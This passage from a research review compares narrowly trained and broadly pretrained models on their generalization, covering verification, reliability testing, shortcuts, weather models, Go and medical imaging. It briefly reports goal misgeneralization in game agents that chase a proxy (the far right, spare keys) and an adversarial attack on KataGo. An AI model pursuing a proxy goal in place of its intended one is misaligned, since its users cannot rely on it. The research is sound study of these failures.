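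The researchers also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice. They could prove the same for all inputs at once only on small networks. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so even these proofs were not completely guaranteed.

The ten rules also fall well short of a proof that aircraft will not collide, because they do not cover, for example, faulty sensors or a pilot on the other aircraft who turns unexpectedly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had already explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time.

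Verification tools now work on much larger networks, and researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The problems still include ACAS Xu, alongside VGG-16, a large image classifier, and vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate limits on the values inside a network, and divides the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose to settle it.

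Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem. Rounding still causes problems. Under earlier rules, judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample that fell slightly outside the permitted limits. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's inputs to meet the limits exactly, but a counterexample whose outputs miss by a tiny margin still earns full points and doesn't count against a tool that claims to have proved the property. According to the report, how some borderline cases are classified will still depend on how a computer rounds numbers.

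A typical problem in the competition is to prove that no small change to one image will alter the network's answer. For the retinal service, such a proof would show that slight noise in one patient's photograph could not change the result. It would not show that the result was correct, or that the service would work for the next patient or on a Nikon camera.

ACAS Xu was easier for two reasons. It has five input values, whereas even a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Engineers can also define "directly ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines a diseased retina. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a formal specification as a program that can determine whether any other program meets the specification. For retinopathy, such a program would have to recognise the disease, which is the task the developers needed machine learning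 for.

Formal proof therefore offers an extra benefit to some narrow systems, but the benefit comes from small models, few inputs and rules that engineers can write down. Narrow training data may allow a smaller model, but it does not reduce the number of pixels or supply the missing definition.

### Very low failure rates

For some uses, even a bound of 1 in 10,000 is far too weak. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

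*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for this level of safety. In its example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to observe one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

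Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system makes only one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, since systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and somebody still has to check each answer. The retinal service partly fits the exception. A computer could process 30,000 photographs in an afternoon, but finding the patients and grading their photographs would take far longer.

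Even when developers fix each fault they find, testing time can grow faster than reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system tested this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The common faults appear early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find and improve the system less when fixed.

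In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers' answers are right.

### Using prior evidence

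Test results are rarely the only evidence. An assessor may also know that the design is simple, that the developers followed good practice, or that similar systems have worked well. The assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine such knowledge with the test results.

An assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge gains little confidence from a record without failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Prior evidence can change this considerably. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) considers an assessor who is 90% sure, before operation begins, that a system contains no dangerous design faults. After any period of operation without a mishap, the chance of completing another period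 five times as long without one is at least 94%.

The calculation allows for the worst kind of remaining fault. A very frequent fault would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden. The worst fault is in between, with about a 70% chance of having stayed hidden so far and a high chance of appearing over the next, longer period. Since the assessor puts the chance of any fault existing at only 10%, the overall risk stays near 6%.

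The result depends heavily on the assessor's starting confidence. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the system is free of faults, a clean year supports a 95% chance of safe operation for just another fifth of a year. Confidence also lasts for less time if the fleet is growing. If a clean record supports five times as much further operation, a manufacturer that adds vehicles at a constant rate can be confident for only about another year and a half after its first clean year.

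Bishop and colleagues note that vehicles with limited tasks in protected settings, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, are easier to develop and assess. But their simplest argument applies only to systems that might plausibly have no dangerous faults. Verified rules could help support that belief about a small controller with only a few of them, but it would be hard to justify for a retinal classifier that developers expect to make some mistakes. For such systems, assessors can instead start from confidence that the failure rate is below a small nonzero figure, but they need evidence for that too.

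Assessors also have to check that their assumptions are cautious for the specific question they are asking. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that no single set of prior beliefs is the most pessimistic for every question. For example, beliefs that give a worst-case estimate of the average failure rate may give an optimistic estimate of the chance that the rate is below a required limit.

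Prior evidence could also legitimately bring the breadth of a model's training into the calculation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an assessor who starts from ignorance should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same reasoning, if ten broadly pretrained models had each kept their accuracy after a change of camera, the assessor could give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. The estimate would hold only if the new model and camera were similar enough to the earlier ones. A record of specialists failing after such changes would likewise count against the next specialist.

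## Why do narrowly trained models fail outside their training data?

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the examples, but many different rules can match the same examples and give different answers on other inputs. The narrower the data, the more of these rules remain possible.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Chest X-rays provide a well-known early example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did. A network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital, without learning anything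 about lungs. Networks could tell the two hospitals apart with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from the small metal marker that technicians place at the edge of an image to show left from right.

This shortcut alone would give a model an AUROC of about 0.86. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we draw one image of each type at random, 73% of the time the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from the NIH, so the hospital alone ranks them correctly. In another 25% of draws, both images are from the same hospital, and guessing ranks about half of those correctly, which brings the total to about 86%.

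The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The held-out test could not reveal the shortcut, because its images had the same markers and rates of disease as the training images.

Adding a second hospital made the training data broader but also created the shortcut. When all the data come from one hospital, a network can't use the hospital to predict who is ill. Variety therefore helps only if the data include enough cases where the cue appears without the disease or the disease without the cue. The retinal clinic could create a similar shortcut if it bought a second camera and used it mainly for its sickest patients.

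### Models that tie on the held-out test

Even without an obvious shortcut, the training data may not determine which rule a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In one example, they trained the same retinal screening network several times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models scored about the same on the held-out test, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

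A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct severity score always equals *d*, a measure of visible damage. In the clinic's photographs, a measure of brightness, *b*, happens to equal *d* as well. A model that predicts

*w*₁*d* + *w*₂*b*

is perfect on these photographs whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. One training run might put all the weight on damage, another all of it on brightness, and a third might split it evenly. Now suppose a new camera adds 3 to every brightness reading. The predictions are then wrong by 3*w*₂, which is 0 for the first model, 3 for the second and 1.5 for the third.

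A single photograph in which *b* and *d* differ would break this tie, but a million more from the old camera would not. Real networks have millions of weights and noisy data, so they need many more examples to break ties, and the features must still differ in those examples. Tang's two methods for grading retinopathy performed almost equally well on Canon images but very differently on Nikon images, which suggests that the choice of method can produce a similar tie.

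Underspecification also limits what a developer can conclude from earlier versions of a model. If one version worked well with a new camera, a retrained version may not, even if it was trained on the same data and has the same held-out score.

### Learning the wrong goal

Training data can also fail to determine which goal a system learns. The coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The coin was always at the far right in training, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned exactly the same reward.

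The agents that ran past the moved coin still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, so a test of skill alone would have missed the problem.

When the researchers then placed the coin at random in only about 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. The agents had already seen a huge number of different levels, but this variety had not helped because the coin was always at the end of the level.

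In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest took one key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. They had learned to value the keys themselves, which were only a means to the reward.

### How much variety is enough?

It is hard to measure how different two games or two hospitals are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore used tasks whose differences can be measured exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to work out linear functions from examples.

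Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, *w*. The transformer receives up to 50 examples, each with ten random numbers, *x*, and the answer *y* = *w* · *x*. It then predicts the answer for a new *x*. Every list of weights is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole of this sphere, and the angle from the pole to the cap's edge measures how broad the training is. At 180° the cap covers the whole sphere.

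The researchers trained 12 models, with caps from 15° to 180°, and tested each on tasks from all over the sphere. Models with caps below about 120° did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse outside it. Models with caps above about 120° did about equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole. When the answers contained noise, the threshold was about 135°. Making the network deeper or changing the number of dimensions did not move the threshold.

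A 120° cap is fairly broad, covering 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and 94% of one in ten. The models that generalized to the whole sphere had therefore already trained on tasks from most of it. Since the threshold stayed near 120° in both cases, it seems to depend on how far the unseen tasks are from the training tasks, rather than on what share of the sphere they make up. With a 120° cap, the farthest unseen task is 60° from the nearest training task.

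The number of training tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside their cap. With more tasks, models with small caps handled new tasks inside the cap, and models with large caps handled new tasks across the whole sphere.

### What specialisation buys

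Within its cap, a specialised model can beat a general method. The inputs have a variance of 1, so if a model uses the weights *v* when the true weights are *w*, its average squared error is |*v* − *w*|². On this sphere that equals

2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *v* and *w*.

Suppose a model has learned that every task lies within 15° of the pole. Before seeing any examples, it can guess the weights at the pole, with an average squared error of at most 2 − 2 cos 15°, or about 0.07. Ordinary least squares, the standard general method, assumes nothing about where the task lies. Its error is 1 without examples, averages 0.5 after five noise-free examples, and falls to zero after ten, when there are enough equations to find all ten weights. But if the true task is at the opposite pole, the narrowly trained model's initial guess has an error of 4, which is worse than answering zero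 every time.

The transformers showed the same trade-off. Given only a few examples, models with caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on tasks inside their cap. With many examples, the model with the 15° cap fell behind. Specialisation therefore made the models more accurate when examples were scarce, but narrowed the range of tasks they could handle. Likewise, a retinal model that has learned the characteristics of one camera's images may need less evidence from each photograph, but it may lose that advantage when the clinic replaces the camera.

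Learning the training distribution better would not prevent this failure. The mathematically optimal predictor for tasks from a cap never guesses weights outside it, because it assigns such tasks zero probability. Models trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this predictor on distant tasks, which was possible only because they had learned their training distribution imperfectly.

These are toy problems, so we can't assume the 120° figure applies to cameras or patients. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers failed after other kinds of change, such as when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks.

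### Removing the strongest storms

AI weather models are a full-scale example of specialist models. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeat that step to forecast further ahead. On average, they now rival or beat the best physics-based models.

AI weather models benefit from a kind of narrowness. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models forecast large-scale weather better when their training data left out small, fast motions. Forecasts from a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for a version that moves one hour at a time. But the more accurate version was less faithful to physics because it did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances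 in the atmosphere.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed extremes from the training data of a model called FourCastNet to see what happens when they are missing. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team prepared five versions of the data, trained five models on each, and tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and Category 5, the strongest class, means below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in this dataset.

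| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All data from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, all strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same cyclones removed only in the western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there, but worse overall than with all data |
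| The same cyclones removed only in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there, but worse overall than with all data |

The random removal shows that the forecasts got worse because the training data lacked strong cyclones, not because there was less data. When the models that had never seen a strong cyclone started from a storm that was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken. These errors are the most dangerous kind for a warning service, and nothing in the forecast revealed them, so detecting them would have required a separate check.

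Standard tests would not have revealed the difference, because the models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones. As with the retinal networks, models that scored equally well on standard tests differed greatly on the cases that mattered most, although here the cause was the training data rather than the random numbers.

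The training data also included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Such storms get their energy differently, and their winds relate differently to pressure. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help, because they work in the same way. The training data therefore need to include cases governed by the same process, rather than just values in the same range.

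### Learning from storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm dropped about 60 mm of rain on Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. Two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days in advance, although the highest figure for that area in their training data was 33 mm (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*).

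One explanation is that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai. Another is that they had learned from storms of the same type elsewhere, some of which brought even more rain. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. The model's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. Its average accuracy on global weather barely changed.

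The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about storms in one place to storms in another. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data falsely taught it that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 mm. Removing the storms from the training data, as in the cyclone experiment, is a cleaner test of extrapolation.

Models can also fail on events similar to those in their training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm of precipitation for five storms outside the tropics that produced about 90 to 100 mm. Its training data included a storm of the same type with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to neural networks smoothing out small-scale detail, which is a separate problem from missing data.

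### Forecasting records

The cyclone and Dubai studies cover few storms. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its heat, cold or wind record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

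Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was better for all three types of record at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

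HRES, the model that performed best here, is based on physics, and its equations of motion hold whether or not the weather breaks a record. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI model with broader training would have done better. Testing that would require comparing narrowly and broadly trained AI models.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute the idea of a cap. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each produce a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that average is 38°C for tomorrow's temperature, and the local record is 40°C. If the temperature breaks the record, a perfect forecast of the average will be more than 2 degrees too low, and the error grows by a degree for each degree above the record. Even a perfect forecast of the average therefore seems to have a cap when judged only on days when records fell.

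Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had predicted a record, and HRES still did better. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking for temperature depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but larger errors when checked against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. For the strength of record winds, HRES did better against both datasets.

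A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat were 21% and 24% better on a standard score. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The results again depended on the choice of reference. They were mixed against ERA5, but the AI ensembles also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

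Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI advantage in forecasting heat grew as temperatures rose further above the old records. This finding needs care, because only 28 cases occurred at the most extreme level they examined, and much of the advantage there came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, one of the leading AI ensembles, did 18% worse than the physics-based one.

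These studies weaken the claim that AI models cannot forecast records, but they do not overturn the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. For example, a record heatwave in London may resemble past heatwaves in Madrid. Wessel and colleagues likewise say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

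### Recent progress on cyclones

Newer AI models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. They could compare predicted paths for 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of these, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the true path a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. GenCast, another AI model, did so for 78%.

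Both models still underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, and their ensembles did not represent the uncertainty correctly. Their storms were about as strong as those in ERA5, which is known to understate cyclone winds, even though their developers had fine-tuned them on a sharper dataset. The models may have inherited this weakness from their original training data, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not test the cause.

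WeatherNext Cyclones learned from a global database of past cyclones as well as from ordinary weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's forecasts of the path, strength and size of cyclones from 2023 to 2025 were, on average, as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. All these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success is consistent with the failure of the FourCastNet models that had none.

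One result does suggest that a model can go beyond its data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built a model that takes the first hours of a storm in southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of rainfall from training, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. But the researchers had specified that the model should generate an extreme storm. A forecaster must also predict that one is coming, which the FourCastNet models failed to do.

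### A closed game with exact rules

Nobody can list everything the atmosphere might do. The board game Go looks much better suited to a narrowly trained model, because its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a program can produce as much training data as it needs by playing against itself. Programs trained this way became far better at Go than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. Its most effective trick was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A skilled human player could learn the trick and use it without a computer.

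Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and self-play covers only those that arise when a strong program plays an opponent like itself. Large rings of this kind rarely arise in such games. Although the task was narrow and the data almost unlimited, the data still left out a type of position that an opponent could create on purpose.

Adding the missing positions to the training data gave only limited protection. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

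This failure came from attackers searching for a weakness, not from a change in conditions such as a new camera or a heatwave. An ordinary opponent might play KataGo for years without discovering the trick. The result therefore matters most for services whose users have a reason to defeat them. Few patients try to fool a retinal screening service, but fraudsters profit from finding mistakes in a service that flags suspicious card payments.

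## Do broadly pretrained models hold up better when conditions change?

In most direct comparisons they do, but the advantage varies widely between tasks, and pretraining sometimes makes a model worse.

### Polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared specialist models with a broadly pretrained model on segmentation, which means marking the pixels in an image that belong to an object. The objects were bowel polyps, breast lesions in ultrasound scans, and skin lesions.

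Kutlusan and Li's broadly pretrained model was the smallest version of DINOv2, the general image network that Tang's retinal classifiers were built on. It had been trained on 142 million natural images, none of them medical or marked with outlines. Kutlusan and Li then trained it further on the medical images, adjusting about 590,000 parameters in a network of 22 million. The specialists were two versions of U-Net, the standard network for medical segmentation. Each had about 8 million parameters, which started at random values and were trained only on the medical images.

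The scores below are Dice coefficients, calculated as twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Repeating one training run changed its scores by up to 0.013, so smaller differences between single runs mean little.

| Test images | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
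| Polyps, same sources as training (average of two sets) | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Breast, same source as training | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| Polyps, ETIS | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.698 |
| Polyps, CVC-T | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| Breast, BrEaST | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Breast, BUS-UCLM | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.705 |
| Skin, ISIC 2016 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
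| Skin, ISIC 2017 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.872 |
| Skin, PH2 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.925 |

DINOv2 and the two U-Nets were about equal on polyp images from the training sources, and the U-Nets were slightly ahead on familiar breast images. DINOv2 beat both U-Nets on all eight outside sets, by 0.008 to 0.107.

The eight sets are weaker evidence than they seem because only five are independent. All 60 images in CVC-T also appear in CVC-ColonDB, and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training images. DINOv2 led on all five independent sets, but its lead over the plain U-Net on PH2, the only skin set among them, was within the noise.

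Kutlusan and Li also varied the amount of training data. Trained on 119 breast images, the residual U-Net matched DINOv2 on familiar images but scored 0.104 lower on outside ones. With 479 images, it scored 0.021 higher on familiar images but still 0.087 lower on outside ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar images would have chosen the specialist. For polyps, the gap on outside images shrank from 0.191 with 130 training images to 0.066 with 1,305, so a specialist with far more data might catch up.

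The comparison does not show that pretraining accounts for the whole advantage, because DINOv2 and the U-Nets are different types of network, and Kutlusan and Li did not test a U-Net with equally broad pretraining. They did find that the type of network was not enough on its own. When they left DINOv2's pretrained parameters unchanged and trained only a tiny output layer, it scored 0.614 on the outside polyp sets, well below the plain U-Net's 0.737.

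None of these models is the best available for polyps. SAM-Mamba, a network designed for that task, scored 0.853 on CVC-ColonDB, compared with 0.769 for the adapted DINOv2. Such designs combine a large pretrained network with polyp-specific components, so a system can benefit from broad pretraining and still be specialised in design.

### The failures behind the averages

All 798 polyp test images contained a polyp, but the adapted DINOv2 found none in 13 of them. The residual U-Net found none in four, and the plain U-Net always found something. When trained on only 130 images, DINOv2 found nothing in 96 of the 576 images in the two largest outside sets, compared with one for the residual U-Net.

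The polyps that DINOv2 missed were mostly small. One possible reason is that DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel-wide image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. A polyp that fills 1% of the image covers only two or three of those 256 patches. Kutlusan and Li did not test this explanation directly.

The plain U-Net always marked something, but sometimes it marked the wrong place. If we count every outside image with a Dice score below 0.1 as a failure, DINOv2 failed on 48 polyp images, the plain U-Net on 54 and the residual U-Net on 69. For breast images, the counts were 31, 57 and 60, respectively.

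Which kind of failure matters more depends on how the system is used. A doctor who checks every marked area can reject a wrong outline, but an empty result gives the doctor nothing to check. If the system instead measures polyps the doctor has already found, an empty result is obviously wrong, while a misplaced outline may produce a plausible measurement.

### A general model with no training for the task

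Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, compared specialist models with an omnimodel (a general model that handles text, images, audio and video) that had received no task-specific training. They asked the image generator in Google's Gemini to outline polyps, breast tumours and retinal blood vessels. For each task, they ran a specialist on its whole test set, then compared the two models on the 5% of images where the specialist did best and the 5% where it did worst.

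| Task | Specialist, its best 5% | Gemini, same images | Specialist, its worst 5% | Gemini, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.974 | 0.877 | 0.043 | 0.236 |
| Breast tumours | 0.952 | 0.705 | 0.031 | 0.211 |
| Retinal vessels | 0.915 | 0.624 | 0.587 | 0.283 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the omnimodel is more robust on hard polyp and breast images. But they chose images on which the other model did badly, which would favour the omnimodel even if the two models were equally good. Suppose two models each fail completely on a random 5% of images and score 0.9 on the rest. On the images where the first model fails, it scores 0 and the second averages about 0.86. Choosing the images where the second model fails would reverse the result.

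The retinal result is therefore the most informative of the three. The specialist scored twice as high as Gemini even on images chosen because the specialist had scored low on them. Retinal vessels are thin, faint lines, and Gemini traced the main ones but missed much of the detail.

The hard images also don't represent a change in conditions, because the breast and retinal specialists were both tested on images from the collections that supplied their training data. A score of 0.236 is better than 0.043, but neither is good enough to be useful in a clinic. The omnimodel dates from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

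### An early result from language tasks

BOSS, a language benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers five tasks, including judging the sentiment of a review and detecting abusive comments. It pairs familiar test data with data from other sources. Fine-tuned models led on the familiar data but lost their lead on the unfamiliar data.

BOSS is now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved so much since. It also did not cleanly compare narrow with broad training, since the fine-tuned models had also been pretrained on general text.

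### When pretraining helps less, or hurts

Physics foundation models are networks pretrained on many kinds of simulation to forecast how a system such as a fluid or a wave will change. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of dynamics. For each design, they tested one version trained from scratch and three pretrained versions of different sizes. The 25 test conditions varied in how much the system changed from one frame to the next and how complicated its starting state was. Three of these conditions matched the training data.

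When the amount of change per frame fell outside the training range, average error rose to 3.24 times its level in familiar conditions for models trained from scratch, 4.22 times for small pretrained models, and 6.28 times for large pretrained models.

Each ratio compares a model's error in unfamiliar conditions with its own error in familiar ones, so these ratios do not show that the pretrained models were less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. If a model's familiar error halves and its unfamiliar error stays the same, its ratio doubles even though the model got no worse. Similarly, when Chu and colleagues trained the models on more complex data, the average error for unfamiliar amounts of change fell from 0.436 to 0.424, while the average ratio rose from 4.33 to 4.98.

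Which models are most brittle therefore depends on the measure. The large pretrained models were the most brittle if brittleness means losing a large share of the performance a model had in familiar conditions. But a user who wants the most accurate forecast in unfamiliar conditions needs to compare the models' errors there rather than the ratios.

Another of their comparisons is stronger evidence against pretraining. It compared each network with and without pretraining, at the same size, and averaged the error over all 25 conditions. Pretraining made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of network and dynamics, and raised the error by 2.3% on average. In one network, Poseidon, pretraining cut the error by 38% on one kind of dynamics but roughly tripled it on another, where errors were already small. Because the average includes familiar conditions, this comparison shows that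 pretraining can hurt, but not how much of the harm came from the change in conditions.

### Broad in findings, narrow in hospitals

Medical imaging gives another reason for caution. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) studied two general models for abdominal CT scans, RADAR, trained on about 425,000 examinations, and Merlin, trained on about 15,000. The study left both networks unchanged and fitted a simple classifier on top of each, using scans of 517 patients from one hospital. It then applied the classifiers to 82 scans from another hospital to distinguish between primary liver cancer, cancer that had spread from elsewhere, and haemangioma (a benign tumour).

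| Method at the second hospital | Accuracy | Malignant tumours called benign |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR, original outputs | 72.0% | 8 of 47 |
| RADAR, classifier from the first hospital | 65.9% | 0 of 47 |
| RADAR, same classifier recalibrated on local scans | 76.8% | 6 of 47 |
| Merlin, classifier from the first hospital | 32.9% | 4 of 47 |
| Merlin, same classifier recalibrated on local scans | 57.3% | 22 of 47 |

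At the second hospital, Merlin's classifier did worse than labelling every scan "haemangioma", which would have been right for 35 of the 82 scans (43%). It misclassified 34 of the 35 haemangiomas as malignant. At the first hospital, a Merlin classifier using the same type of scan had been right 51.5% of the time, even though it distinguished five tumour types instead of three.

RADAR's results are less clear. At the second hospital, a classifier fitted at the first was less accurate than RADAR's original outputs, but with only 82 scans the difference could be due to chance. The classifier never made the most dangerous error, calling a malignant tumour benign. Recalibrating it on scans from the second hospital raised its accuracy, but it then made that error in six cases.

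Training a model on many diagnoses does not make up for a lack of variety in the conditions that will change. RADAR scores 146 findings and Merlin covers more than a thousand diagnosis codes, but each learned from the scans of a single institution. Merlin's training scans also came almost entirely from one phase, when the injected dye reaches the veins, while the second hospital's scans came from an earlier phase. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain some of Merlin's errors.

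The study shows that broad pretraining does not guarantee that a model can be moved safely from one hospital to another. It doesn't show that a specialist model would have done better, because it did not test one at the second hospital.

A large general model may also outperform a small specialist because of its size or design, which could easily be mistaken for a benefit of broad training. In *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the same collection of heart scans to reconstruct clear images from incomplete scanner data. At centres absent from the training data, their larger model did best, while a small network did up to 9% worse than the conventional method on a standard measure of image quality. Because the networks had the same training data, the difference between them must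 have come from their size or design.

### Effective robustness

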